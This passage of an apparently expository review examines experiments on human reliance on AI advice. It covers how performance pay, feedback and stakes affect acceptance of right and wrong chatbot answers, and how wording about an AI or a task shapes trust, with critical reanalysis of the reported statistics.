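Greiner and colleagues estimated how well the algorithm's price and the person's first estimate predicted the true price. In the group with the plain AI description, the true price was 0.85 higher on average for each increase of 1 in the algorithm's price, with the person's first estimate held constant. It was only 0.05 higher for each increase of 1 in the person's estimate. Weighting the two in the same proportion would give the algorithm about 94 percent of the weight.

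That figure is less precise than it looks, because the thousands of estimates were of only a small number of true prices. The comparison with people who had no advice still supports the same conclusion. Access to the AI's advice lowered error by about 18 points on the first apartment and 24 on the last five.

More reliance was therefore an improvement here, unlike in the hotel-review experiment, where half the advice was wrong. Because no group received poor advice, the experiment does not show that performance pay made participants better at telling good advice from bad. They might also have given more weight to a bad algorithm. Greiner and colleagues could have tested this by giving some groups a model with much larger errors.

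### More reliance, but hardly less error

People with performance pay gave more weight to good advice, but their final estimates were not clearly more accurate. With the plain AI description, the published estimates imply an average improvement of about 0.7 points across the ten apartments, which is small compared with the effect of having advice at all. Greiner and colleagues reported in the early abstract that financial incentives had improved performance, but in the abstract of their January 2024 working paper they mentioned only greater effort and reliance.

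They suggest that the benefit was hidden because people differed greatly in their first estimates and in how much weight they gave the advice. To test this, they recalculated everyone's final estimate as if each person had given the advice their group's average weight. In this simulation, performance pay lowered error by 1.5 points (p ≈ 0.02). In two other simulations, which removed the variation in other ways, the reductions were 1.3 and 0.3 points in the group with the plain AI description. The results for tournament pay were less consistent.

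The simulations show what would have happened if people had behaved more uniformly, but not that an actual improvement was hidden, because it also matters on which apartments people gave the algorithm's price more weight. Suppose the algorithm's price is exactly right, and a participant's first estimates are off by 10 on one apartment and by 50 on another. If she gives the algorithm's price a weight of 0.4 on both, her final errors are 6 and 30, an average of 18.

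Suppose performance pay raises her average weight to 0.5. If she gets there by using 0.6 on the first apartment only, her errors are 4 and 30, and her average error falls by just 1 point. If she uses 0.6 on the second apartment only, her errors are 6 and 20, and her average error falls by 5 points. The first pattern would produce the Vienna result, in which the weight of advice clearly rises but accuracy hardly changes.

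In the actual data, the link between weight and error was weak. People who adopted the advice completely had errors only about 3.3 points lower than people who ignored it, after adjusting for pay and the apartment. Many of those who ignored it had probably started close to the right price. At that rate, an additional 0.09 of weight would reduce error by only 0.3 points, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 earlier studies and likewise found that incentives most often made no difference to average performance.

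### When pay made people abandon a good formula

Two older experiments had suggested that paying for accuracy would reduce reliance on an aid. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict whether each of 20 students had won honours, based on the students' grades. The participants had a simple formula that they knew was right 70 percent of the time, and the researchers warned them that it was hard to beat.

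People who earned 10 cents a prediction used the formula less than unpaid people and got fewer predictions right. Camerer and Hogarth give the accuracy as 66 percent without pay and 63 percent with it in their text, but as 70 and 64 percent in their table. Always following the formula would have given an expected accuracy of 70 percent.

In *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings* (1990), Ashton asked people to predict companies' bond ratings from three financial measures, with a prize for the best two of 51 participants. The prize raised the average number of right answers from 4.64 to 5.58 among people without an aid, but lowered it from 6.38 to 6.04 among people who also had a score to guide them.

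Camerer and Hogarth argue that money made people in both experiments try harder, which they did by adding their own judgment to a formula that worked better without it. *The effects of monetary incentives on effort and task performance* (Bonner and Sprinkle, 2002) distinguishes how long people work from what they direct their effort towards. On this account, the paid participants directed their effort towards beating the formula.

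Ashton's evidence for harm is weak. Even if each group had 51 people, the published variances imply a standard error of about 0.3 for the fall of 0.34, so chance could easily explain it. The spread of scores changed more, with the variance rising from 1.85 to 3.35. We would expect this if some people ignored the aid and took risks, which a contest for two prizes encourages. Camerer and Hogarth warned that many of the studies in which incentives did harm had unclear results, and urged researchers to repeat them.

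Competition cannot fully explain the conflict with the Vienna experiment. Arkes and colleagues found that people used the formula less when they were paid for each right answer, and Greiner and colleagues found more reliance even under tournament pay.

A better explanation may be how much people relied on the aid to begin with. In the honours experiment, unpaid participants scored close to the formula's accuracy, so most were probably already following it, and pay could hardly make them follow it more. In Vienna, people with fixed pay rated their use of the algorithm at about 47, which left plenty of room for an increase.

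The order of events also differed. Participants in Vienna could put extra effort into a first estimate before they saw the algorithm's price, and they spent nearly all their extra time on that estimate. People who have a formula from the start have no separate first step, so if they want to do more than apply the formula, they have to second-guess it.

The yes-or-no answer may have made this worse. A person who doubts an algorithm's price can still move most of the way towards it, but a person who disagrees with the formula about whether a student won honours has to reject its answer completely. The participants also knew that the formula would be wrong about six or so of the 20 students, which may have tempted them to look for those six.

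How heavily the pay rule penalizes errors may also matter. In *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991), people repeatedly predicted an outcome from two clues. Incentives improved performance when scoring was lenient but reduced it when errors were penalized heavily. Camerer and Hogarth attribute the decline to people experimenting more under the harsh rule. Someone who experiments will sometimes depart from a good formula, but the experiments on decision aids differ in too many other ways to isolate this effect.

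Overconfidence is another possible explanation, since people who overrate their own judgment are more likely to think they can beat an aid. Greiner and colleagues classed 65 percent of the participants with advice as overconfident. Performance pay raised these people's weight of advice by 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the rest. The difference between these increases is not statistically significant, but overconfident people clearly did not respond to performance pay by abandoning the algorithm.

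If people abandon a formula because they don't see why it is hard to beat, teaching them might work better than paying them. *Education Increases Decision-rule Use* found that a short lesson led people to use a rule more when predicting other people's performance. Their predictions became more accurate, but only temporarily.

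## Chatbots that give wrong answers: bonuses, feedback and the option to say “I don't know”

The algorithm in the Vienna experiment gave good advice, so people were right to follow it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a chatbot that was wrong about half the time and let them choose whether to consult it. In one experiment, people with bonuses and feedback rejected its wrong answers about twice as often as people with neither. But they were also much better than the other group at the task without the chatbot, and its wrong answers seemed to lower their performance more relative to that higher baseline.

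### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. In an invented example, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs 20 cents, but then the notebook would cost $2.20 and the total would be $2.40. The right answer is 10 cents. As in the maze experiment, someone who checks a wrong answer can see that it fails.

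Each puzzle appeared next to a chat window with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. For each puzzle, the chatbot was randomly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases. Participants did not know this. They typed their own answers and were free to ignore the chatbot.

In Study 1, a laboratory experiment with 359 people, those without a chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71.0 percent right when it gave right answers and 31.5 percent when it gave wrong ones. The chatbot group's figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When people asked and got a wrong answer, they adopted it 79.8 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their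 answers than those without it (77.0 against 65.3 out of 100).

### A bonus and feedback in one package

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tested whether people could be more careful if they had a reason to be. They recruited 450 people online and gave one group 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. That group also learned after every puzzle whether their answer was right. The control group got no bonus or feedback.

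When people asked the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, the control group rejected that answer 20.0 percent of the time, while the other group rejected it 42.3 percent of the time. The other group also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2 percent, against 87.6 percent in the control group).

The experiment had no group that received only a bonus or only feedback, so the improvement could have come from either one or from the combination. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw describes the experiment as paying people more for right answers and does not mention feedback. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) mentions both the bonus and feedback.

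A bonus gives people a reason to check the chatbot's answers. Feedback can change behaviour even among people who don't care about the money. Someone who copies the chatbot's answer and then reads that it was wrong learns that the chatbot makes mistakes, which nobody in the control group learned this way. People also learn about the puzzles from feedback. Someone whose first quick answer is wrong will probably slow down on the next puzzle, with or without a chatbot.

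Feedback can have a large effect on its own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot, and varied whether they learned the right answer afterward. A chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 21 percent of the time with feedback and 48 percent without it. In Study 3, by comparison, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 80.0 to 57.7 percent.

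Jones and colleagues also tested a chatbot that was wrong only half the time, which gave people weaker evidence that it was unreliable. With feedback, people adopted its answer in 77 percent of disagreements on the first question and 54 percent on the fourth. Each figure comes from only about 22 answers, so the size of the fall is uncertain. In the same experiment, even after four rounds of feedback, the always-wrong chatbot still persuaded 61 percent of people on a final question that they had been unsure about.

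Researchers can separate feedback from pay by using them at different times. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), participants got feedback during a practice phase, and only their answers in the next phase could earn money. The researchers withheld feedback then so that participants would not keep revising their beliefs about the machine's errors. To measure the effects of both feedback and pay, a study needs four groups: bonus only, feedback only, both, and neither.

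Shaw and Nave could partly separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback with the data they have. Participants answered their first puzzle before receiving any feedback, so a difference between the groups on that puzzle would come from the bonus or from knowing that feedback was coming. If the groups differed only on later puzzles, feedback would be the likelier cause.

### The same chatbot against a higher baseline

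In Study 3, everyone solved one of the seven puzzles without the chatbot, at a random point in the sequence. This gives an unaided baseline for each group.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Effect of a right chatbot | +26.1 points | +16.8 points |
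| Effect of a wrong chatbot | −11.7 points | −18.7 points |

The bonus and feedback raised accuracy in every row, but most when there was no chatbot, so the measured benefit of good advice shrank by about 9 points and the measured harm from bad advice grew by 7. In the interview with Wharton Executive Education, Nave describes a good AI system as one that "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". By that standard, the chatbot did worse in the group given the bonus and feedback, even though that group rejected more of its errors.

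These results are compatible because people in the bonus group were better at the puzzles. Someone who has worked out that the pen costs 10 cents will reject an answer of 20 cents, whatever she thinks of chatbots. Some of the extra rejections may come from better puzzle-solving rather than more suspicion of AI. People who can solve more puzzles alone can also lose more right answers by following a chatbot's wrong ones.

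The bonus and feedback hardly changed the chatbot's influence if the effects are expressed as shares of the answers people would have got right or wrong alone. With wrong advice, the control group lost 28 percent of their right answers (11.7 of 42.4 points) and the bonus group lost 29 percent (18.7 of 64.2). With right advice, the control group made 45 percent fewer errors and the bonus group 47 percent fewer. This fits Shaw and Nave's conclusion that cognitive surrender persists, which they base on the gap between accuracy with right and wrong advice (37.8 points in the control group and 35.5 in the bonus group).

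For someone deciding whether to provide the chatbot, the number of right answers matters more than these shares. Across all the puzzles with a chatbot, the control group got 49.6 percent right, about 7 percentage points better than without it. The bonus group got 63.3 percent right, about 1 point worse than without it. A researcher testing this chatbot could therefore conclude that it helps or that it doesn't, depending on whether the participants had a reason to try hard.

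The figures also imply how accurate the chatbot would have to be before it was worth having. If a is the share of its answers that are right, it raises accuracy in the control group when

$$26.1\,a > 11.7\,(1 - a)$$

which is true once a exceeds 31 percent. In the bonus group, the same calculation gives 53 percent. (Both figures assume that people would treat a better or worse chatbot the same way, which is doubtful for a group that gets feedback.) Incentives can move the unaided baseline this much, so a study that compares people with and without an AI is fair only if it pays both groups alike.

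The baseline is the weak part of these calculations, because each person gave only one unaided answer. The 64.2 percent comes from 212 answers and the 42.4 percent from 238. (The methods section gives the group sizes the other way round, but only the sizes used here fit the published standard errors.) If all answers are treated as independent, the fall in the benefit of good advice has a p-value of roughly 0.07 and the growth in the harm from bad advice has one of roughly 0.19, so either could be chance.

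Shaw and Nave also pooled their three studies, which gives a much larger control group with 1,530 unaided answers. In that group, the chatbot's effect was about +25 points when it was right and −15 when it was wrong. By comparison, the benefit in the bonus group is still about 8 points smaller, but the harm is only about 4 points larger. This is not a randomized comparison, because the pooled group includes people from the laboratory and people who never had a chatbot, but it suggests that the reduced benefit is a more reliable finding than the increased harm.

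### Thirty seconds per puzzle

A time limit, by contrast, lowered baseline accuracy. In Study 2, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave one group 30 seconds per puzzle and counted late answers as wrong. Accuracy without the chatbot fell from 46.9 to 32.6 percent, and accuracy with it fell from 51.9 to 38.9 percent. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 5 points without a time limit and 6 points with one.

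Shaw and Nave conclude that a chatbot protects people from time pressure when it is right. Among people who used it at least twice, accuracy with right advice fell by only about 9 points under a time limit, from 80.0 to 71.3 percent. But those people chose to use it and may differ from the rest in other ways. In the pooled analysis of everyone, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and when the chatbot was right, so on average it gave no protection.

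### Film questions and nearly always wrong advice

Participants in these puzzle studies gave an answer even when they had no idea, or at least nobody counted how often they declined. This matters because a person who has to answer loses nothing by copying a chatbot. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, in which people could leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

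All participants answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a chatbot would tend to invent an answer. They used StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash and did not tell participants its name. In Study 1a, participants could ask the model each question directly. In the later studies, participants instead saw one of three preset answers, taken from the model's responses in Study 1a.

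Without AI, participants declined to answer 36 percent of the questions in Study 1a and 44 percent in Study 1b. When they could ask the AI, they declined 6 and 3 percent. Neither study rewarded accuracy.

Of the 18 stock answers given as AI advice, 16 were wrong, one was right (the turtle in the film *Momo* is green) and one was partly right (white uniforms with dark blue trim, where the real ones are white and red). Someone who copied every answer would score about 6 percent, or 11 percent if they shortened the uniform answer to "white", which the researchers accepted. In the three later studies, people who had AI advice and no money at stake scored 10.0, 10.5 and 7.2 percent, about what copying alone would produce. People without AI scored 27 to 28 percent.

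Whether it was sensible to rely on the AI depends on how accurate participants had reason to think it was. Marcoccia and colleagues instead judge by its actual accuracy. They argue that because the advice was so poor, participants who declined to answer less often cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But nobody told participants that the advice was bad, and the researchers describe no feedback that would have shown them. People might also expect a chatbot to know film trivia. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right about the others. Without a measure of what participants expected, the experiments can't show how much of the copying was careless.

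### Ten cents to gain, ten cents to lose

Studies 2 to 4 compared people with and without AI, and with and without money at stake. With stakes, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. If γ is the reward, β the penalty and p the probability of being right, answering pays when

$$p\,\gamma - (1 - p)\,\beta > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{\beta}{\gamma + \beta}$$

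If the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, a person should answer only if she is more than 50 percent sure. Without a penalty, any guess is worth making.

In the table, each pair of figures gives the result without stakes and then with them.

| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, without AI | 17.3% → 21.1% | 31.7% → 40.7% | 34.5% → 39.3% |
| Declined, with AI | 1.4% → 1.8% | 1.7% → 7.8% | 1.2% → 7.1% |
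| Right, without AI | 27.6% → 33.4% | 27.8% → 26.9% | 27.1% → 27.1% |
| Right, with AI | 10.0% → 17.3% | 10.5% → 16.0% | 7.2% → 14.3% |
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | Advice always shown |

Stakes made people ask the AI less often and raised the accuracy of people who had access to it. Both effects were statistically clear in every study that measured them. The result agrees with the maze experiment, in which a larger bonus reduced overreliance, and complements the work of Jones and colleagues. Feedback or money alone can make people resist a chatbot's wrong answers, so either could have produced the improvement in Shaw and Nave's Study 3.

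In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically next to each question, and stakes still doubled accuracy from 7.2 to 14.3 percent. Asking for bad advice less often therefore can't fully explain the gain. At least some people must have read the advice and rejected it.

Even so, people with AI answered far too often. In Study 2, with stakes, they got 17.3 percent of questions right, declined 1.8 percent and got the remaining 80.9 percent wrong. Under the stated rule, that is an average loss of 6.4 cents per question, whereas declining every question would have cost nothing. People without AI lost 1.2 cents per question.

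People's confidence helps explain the losses with AI. Study 2 asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer, and with stakes the average was 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it. If people meant these ratings as probabilities, those with AI were well above the 50 percent threshold, so they had good reason to answer given that they mistakenly believed the AI. It is harder to explain why people without AI declined so few questions when their average rating was below the threshold.

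Stakes also raised accuracy without AI in Study 2, from 27.6 to 33.4 percent (p = 0.005), though much less than in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Accuracy with AI rose by 7.3 points, so the gap between people with and without AI narrowed by only 1.5 points. In Studies 3 and 4, accuracy without AI did not change, and the gap narrowed by 6 to 7 points. Stakes raised accuracy with AI by much the same amount in all three studies, so this difference is visible only because each study included a group without AI.

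Stakes would probably not raise accuracy without AI on film questions unless people looked up the answers, because nobody can work out the colour of a uniform by thinking harder. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked answers up. If stakes had led many people to search online, accuracy without AI should have risen in Studies 3 and 4 as well. It did not, so the rise in Study 2 may be due to chance or to something particular to that study.

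### The interaction that did not appear

Before Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that stakes would make people decline to answer more often, but less so when AI was available. They found no significant interaction between stakes and AI availability in any of the three studies (p = 0.312, 0.506 and 0.784). They conclude that the two affect people's willingness to decline largely independently.

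That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. In Study 3, stakes increased how often participants declined to answer by 8.9 points without AI and by 6.2 points with it. The difference, about −3 points, has a 95 percent interval of roughly −11 to +5, so the data are compatible both with AI not changing the effect of stakes and with AI cancelling it completely.

The answer also depends on the scale, as it did for Shaw and Nave's chatbot. With AI and no stakes, people declined to answer so rarely that a rise of 6 percentage points is a very large relative change. Stakes multiplied the odds of declining by about 1.5 without AI and about 5 with it in Study 3, and by about 1.2 and 6 in Study 4. Measured by odds, stakes mattered more when AI was available, the opposite of the prediction. The ratios are imprecise because people declined so rarely, but they show that "independent" here means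 only that the differences in percentage points were similar.

In Studies 3 and 4, stakes and access to AI did interact in their effect on accuracy. Stakes improved accuracy only for people who had AI. This is unsurprising, because those people could improve by ignoring the AI, while people without it had nothing comparable to gain.

### How a confidence question may turn silence into guesses

The share of questions that people declined without AI or stakes varied a great deal between studies, although the questions were always the same.

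| | Asked for confidence? | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Fall in declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | No | 36% | 6% | 29 points |
| Study 1b | No | 44% | 3% | 41 points |
| Study 2 | Yes | 17% | 1% | 16 points |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 30 points |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 33 points |

Study 2 is the exception, and it is also the only study that asked participants how confident they were. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that this question had encouraged people to guess, so they dropped it from Study 3. Their explanation is plausible, because "How confident are you about your answer?" makes little sense to someone who has not given an answer. The question also lets people admit ignorance without choosing "I don't know", by typing a guess and rating their confidence at, say, 5 out of 100. The average rating in this group was 29.6.

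If the confidence question was the cause, it led people to answer questions they might otherwise have left unanswered, and nearly all of those extra answers were wrong. Without AI or stakes, people got 27.6 percent of the questions right in Study 2, 27.8 percent in Study 3 and 27.1 percent in Study 4. But they got 55 percent of the questions wrong in Study 2, compared with about 40 percent in the other two.

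The confidence question would then have roughly halved the main result. Access to AI reduced declining to answer by 16 points in Study 2 and by 30 in Study 3. Hardly anyone with AI declined in either study, so the difference between the two reductions came almost entirely from how often people without AI declined.

Comparisons like these are only suggestive because participants were not randomly assigned to studies. Each experiment recruited new people at a different time and excluded earlier participants. Studies 1a and 1b had identical conditions for people without AI, except that 1b was restricted to Americans, and their results still differed by 8 points. The 14-point difference between Studies 2 and 3 is too large to attribute to sampling chance (p well below 0.001), but the test does not rule out some other change in who was taking surveys that week. Study 4's figure of 35 percent is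 better support, because the rate stayed high after the confidence question was removed.

The effect of stakes raises the same problem, with an additional confound. Stakes increased how often people without AI declined to answer by 3.8 points in Study 2, which could easily be chance, and by 8.9 points in Study 3, which was statistically significant. Between the two studies, Marcoccia and colleagues had removed the confidence question and begun reminding people of the payment rule before every question. Either change could have made the stakes more effective. Neither may have, though, because the difference between the two effects is about 5 points, with a standard error of about the same size. Researchers could find out by running all the versions at once and randomly assigning people to rate their confidence or not, and to see the reminder or not.

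## Words that describe the AI and the task

The words researchers use to describe an AI to participants could affect how people respond to it. Some researchers call it an "algorithm", others a "computer program" or a "robot". Vasconcelos and colleagues always wrote "the AI" in their maze experiments, because earlier research had linked human-like descriptions to higher trust. Experiments that changed only the wording mostly found small effects on trust, and several found none. The larger effects came from wording that gave people information about whether the AI suited the task.

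### Expectations, standards and hints

Wording can change how accurate people expect an AI to be and how accurate it must be before they will use it. It can also suggest what the researcher hopes to find, and some participants may go along with the suggestion, an effect psychologists call experimenter demand.

A person's behaviour alone doesn't separate expectations from standards. Suppose that someone follows an AI when the accuracy she expects, p, is at least the accuracy she requires, t:

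$$p \ge t$$

If a participant expects the AI to be 70 percent accurate but requires 75 percent, she rejects its advice. She would accept the advice if a new description of the AI raised her expectation to 80 percent or lowered her requirement to 65. To find out whether the expectation or the requirement changed, researchers have to ask people what accuracy they expect, as Biswas and colleagues did, or tell everyone the true figure.

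Demand effects should be weaker when mistakes cost participants money, because trying to please the researcher could then lose them money. They should disappear when people don't know they are in a study. They should also affect questionnaire answers more than decisions, because participants lose nothing by giving a polite rating.

### "Algorithm", "robot" and "artificial intelligence"

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested ten terms that researchers had used for similar systems. In the first study, each of 397 people saw one term, with no other information, and rated the system it described. People thought "artificial intelligence" was more capable than a "decision support system" or a "sophisticated statistical model". The choice of term accounted for 18 percent of the variation in rated capability and 44 percent in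 familiarity.

The same people then compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no clear difference to these ratings. On a five-point scale, average ratings for the other nine terms were between 0.14 points below and 0.04 points above those for "artificial intelligence", and the standard errors rule out differences of more than about 0.4. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison led people to treat every term as simply "not a human".

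In their second study, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris and rated how much they trusted the decision-maker, on a scale from 1 to 7. The decision-maker was a manager or one of six kinds of system, and the task was either assigning Chris a machine part to check or evaluating his work from recordings of his calls with customers. About 44 people read each of the 14 versions.

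In Langer and colleagues' story about evaluating Chris, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues describe this as an overall result, but the way they set up the regression means it applies only to that story. The statistical model was the most trusted system there and the least trusted in the other story.

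Expected ability doesn't easily explain this pattern. Participants in the first study rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than a "sophisticated statistical model", yet participants in the second study trusted it less to evaluate an employee. People may apply a different standard when a system judges a person, or the term may remind them of worrying news stories. A study that asked the same people about both expected accuracy and trust could narrow down the explanations.

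Langer and colleagues also used their second study to show that the choice of term can determine whether a finding replicates. Lee had earlier found no clear difference in trust between a manager and an algorithm that assigned work. Langer and colleagues found the same when the system was called a "computer program" or "robot", but with the other four terms people trusted it significantly less than the manager. One of those four was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so the term cannot fully explain the different result. With groups this small, chance could also explain why the difference was statistically significant for some terms and not for others.

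### Apps that "understand" and apps that "encode"

Some critics of the AI industry argue that words such as "understands" and "knows" make people trust software too much. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 954 people and 16 fictional products. In the human-like description, a restaurant app "understands your dining preferences" and "remembers your previous ratings". In the plain one, it "creates a model of your dining inclinations" and "stores" the ratings.

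Participants chose between two products of a similar kind, such as a restaurant app and an investment app. One product, picked at random, had a human-like description and the other had a plain one. In the first study, 333 people said which product they would trust for themselves (personal trust) and, on the same page, which would give its users better output (general trust). In the second, 307 people answered only the personal question and 314 answered only the general one.

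The table gives the share of choices that went to the product with the human-like description. A share of 50 percent means the wording had no effect.

| | Both asked: personal | Both asked: general | Only personal asked | Only general asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight pairs | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Restaurant and investment apps | 57.3% | 57.0% | 54.2% | 51.1% |
| Finance and email assistants | 55.8% | 53.0% | 55.7% | 48.7% |
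| Military drones | 43.0% | 47.8% | 49.5% | 52.6% |

The first row is good evidence that human-like wording has little effect on average. In the two studies combined, a product's share of the personal-trust choices rose by about 2 percentage points when its description became human-like and its rival's became plain. The 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to 5 points, so a large average effect is very unlikely.

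Effects in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. Across the eight pairs and four columns, five of the 32 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. Only the finance and email assistants had a significant result in both studies, and only for personal trust. Participants' preference for plain wording in the drone pair disappeared in the second study. But the two studies used different kinds of human-like words for each pair, so the change may be due to the words or to asking one question instead of two.

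One published effect comes from uneven group sizes. Inie and colleagues report that people preferred the plain description of Judy, a legal system for juries (p = 0.003), and suggest that phrases such as "Judy's brain" put people off. But 346 people saw the plain version and only 274 saw the human-like one, so people would have chosen plain Judy more times in total even if the wording had no effect. People chose Judy 50.0 percent of the time with the plain description and 46.7 percent with the human-like one, a difference that could easily be chance.

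The wording of the question might matter more than the wording of the description. In the second study, people asked which assistant they preferred for themselves favored the human-like finance and email assistants, but people asked which would give better output did not. If human-like words had raised expected accuracy, the effect should have appeared in both groups. People may have found the human-like assistants more pleasant. But the gap between the two groups has a p-value of roughly 0.1, and across all eight pairs the two questions produced nearly the same result.

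The plain descriptions also removed details other than human qualities. The human-like email assistant was "powered by artificial intelligence", while the plain one used "automatic pattern matching". One participant who chose the plain version said they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". This person had not realized that both descriptions referred to the same technology, and their choice reflects the label "AI" more than the human-like language.

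In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three situations involving AI in cars. Here too, the label did not significantly change people's main judgments, but those who had read about "trustworthy" AI rated it higher for ease of use and benevolence. Demand effects could explain the higher ratings, since a text about trustworthy AI makes it fairly obvious which answer would fit. *Trustworthy* also suggests good intentions in a way that *reliable* does not, so some people may have based their ratings on the meaning of the word.

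*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) cites these two null results as a reason to test each technology separately and to measure more than trust. Neither Inie and colleagues nor Dorsch and Deroy tested reliance, because their participants received no advice from the systems.

### A history of AI and a recipe for tiramisu

Longer descriptions did no better. *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 280 Italians read one of three texts: a "human-centred" history of AI, a technical description of its performance on language and reasoning tasks, or, as a control, a recipe for tiramisu. Everyone then rated six imaginary AI systems on seven-point scales. The systems either made recommendations or generated content, for use in medicine, insurance or personal relationships.

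The texts had no significant effect on trust or on willingness to recommend the systems or admit using them. The only hint of an effect was on willingness to follow the AI, which averaged 4.51 after the technical text, 4.30 after the recipe and 4.25 after the history. Based on the published standard errors, the difference between the technical text and the recipe could be anything from about zero to half a point.

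This null result is more informative than most because the researchers checked that participants had taken in the text. Those who didn't answer at least four of six questions correctly had to read it again. The technical text was harder to follow, though. It averaged 3.22 out of 5 for comprehensibility, compared with 4.18 for the history and 4.58 for the recipe. Readers who struggled with it may have missed some of any benefit from the technical detail.

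Guidi and colleagues had expected the history to help in medicine and relationships, and the technical text to help in insurance, but neither did. Trust depended instead on the task. People trusted AI most in insurance, less in medicine and least in relationships, and they trusted systems that made recommendations more than those that generated content.

The comparison between texts and tasks is somewhat biased against the texts. Each participant read one text but rated all six systems, which made the differences between systems easy to notice. Comparisons within the same person are also more precise. In addition, the texts were about AI in general, and learning how the field developed gives a reader little reason to revise her opinion of a particular insurance app.

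### Favourable words that reduced reliance

Describing a particular feature of the AI can have more effect, though not always the effect its designers want. In *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) randomly assigned 592 people to different descriptions of an AI that helps consumers with electricity tariffs whose prices vary over time. The descriptions gave the same facts but presented the AI's autonomy, or its ability to learn, either positively or negatively.

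Positive wording about learning raised trust, while positive wording about autonomy lowered reliance. Demand effects probably don't explain the second result, because if the researcher praised the AI's independence, participants who wanted to please the researcher would presumably have relied on it more. Praise for autonomy may instead have reminded people that the AI could act without them, which would lead them to hold it to a higher standard even if they thought it was just as accurate. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) also reports that a seemingly attractive description made people rely on an AI less.

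Strunk and colleagues also found that trust "fully mediates" the link between reliance and the wording about learning, meaning that the wording had no remaining association with reliance once the analysis accounted for trust. This is consistent with the wording raising trust, and trust raising reliance. But the researchers randomly assigned only the wording, so people who were going to rely on the AI anyway may also have rated it as more trustworthy, which would produce a similar pattern.

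The study compared positive with negative wording, so either could have caused the difference. Praise for autonomy may have put people off, or criticism of it may have reassured them, perhaps by suggesting that the AI would leave decisions to them. Adding a group given a neutral description would show which wording had the effect.

### One stock market, two descriptions

The words that describe the task can matter as well as those that describe the AI. The idea that people rely less on algorithms for tasks that seem subjective comes largely from *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019). It reports four online studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000.

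Some of the evidence from Castelo and colleagues compares different tasks. Their summary for marketers, *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), reports that 2.1 percent of people clicked on an advertisement for dating advice from a human and 0.5 percent on one for dating advice from an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8 and 1.6 percent. Dating and finance differ in many ways besides how subjective they seem, including what a person can lose, so subjectivity may not explain the result. Castelo and colleagues also say that people rely on algorithms less when the consequences are greater. Comparisons between tasks are weak evidence for that too, because the tasks differ in more than their consequences.

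In another experiment, everyone did the same task, predicting the future value of a stock index with an algorithm's help, but the researchers varied how they described it. Some participants read that stock prices depend on objective numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive prices. The researchers also varied whether participants read that algorithms can do things that seem to need human intuition, such as creating music and understanding emotions.

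| Reliance on the algorithm | Task described as subjective | Task described as objective |
|---|---|---|
| Without the text on human-like abilities | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| With the text on human-like abilities | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Describing the task as subjective roughly halved reliance. This effect was much larger than that of human-like wording on choices between apps. Judging by their scale, the reliance figures are probably weights of advice.

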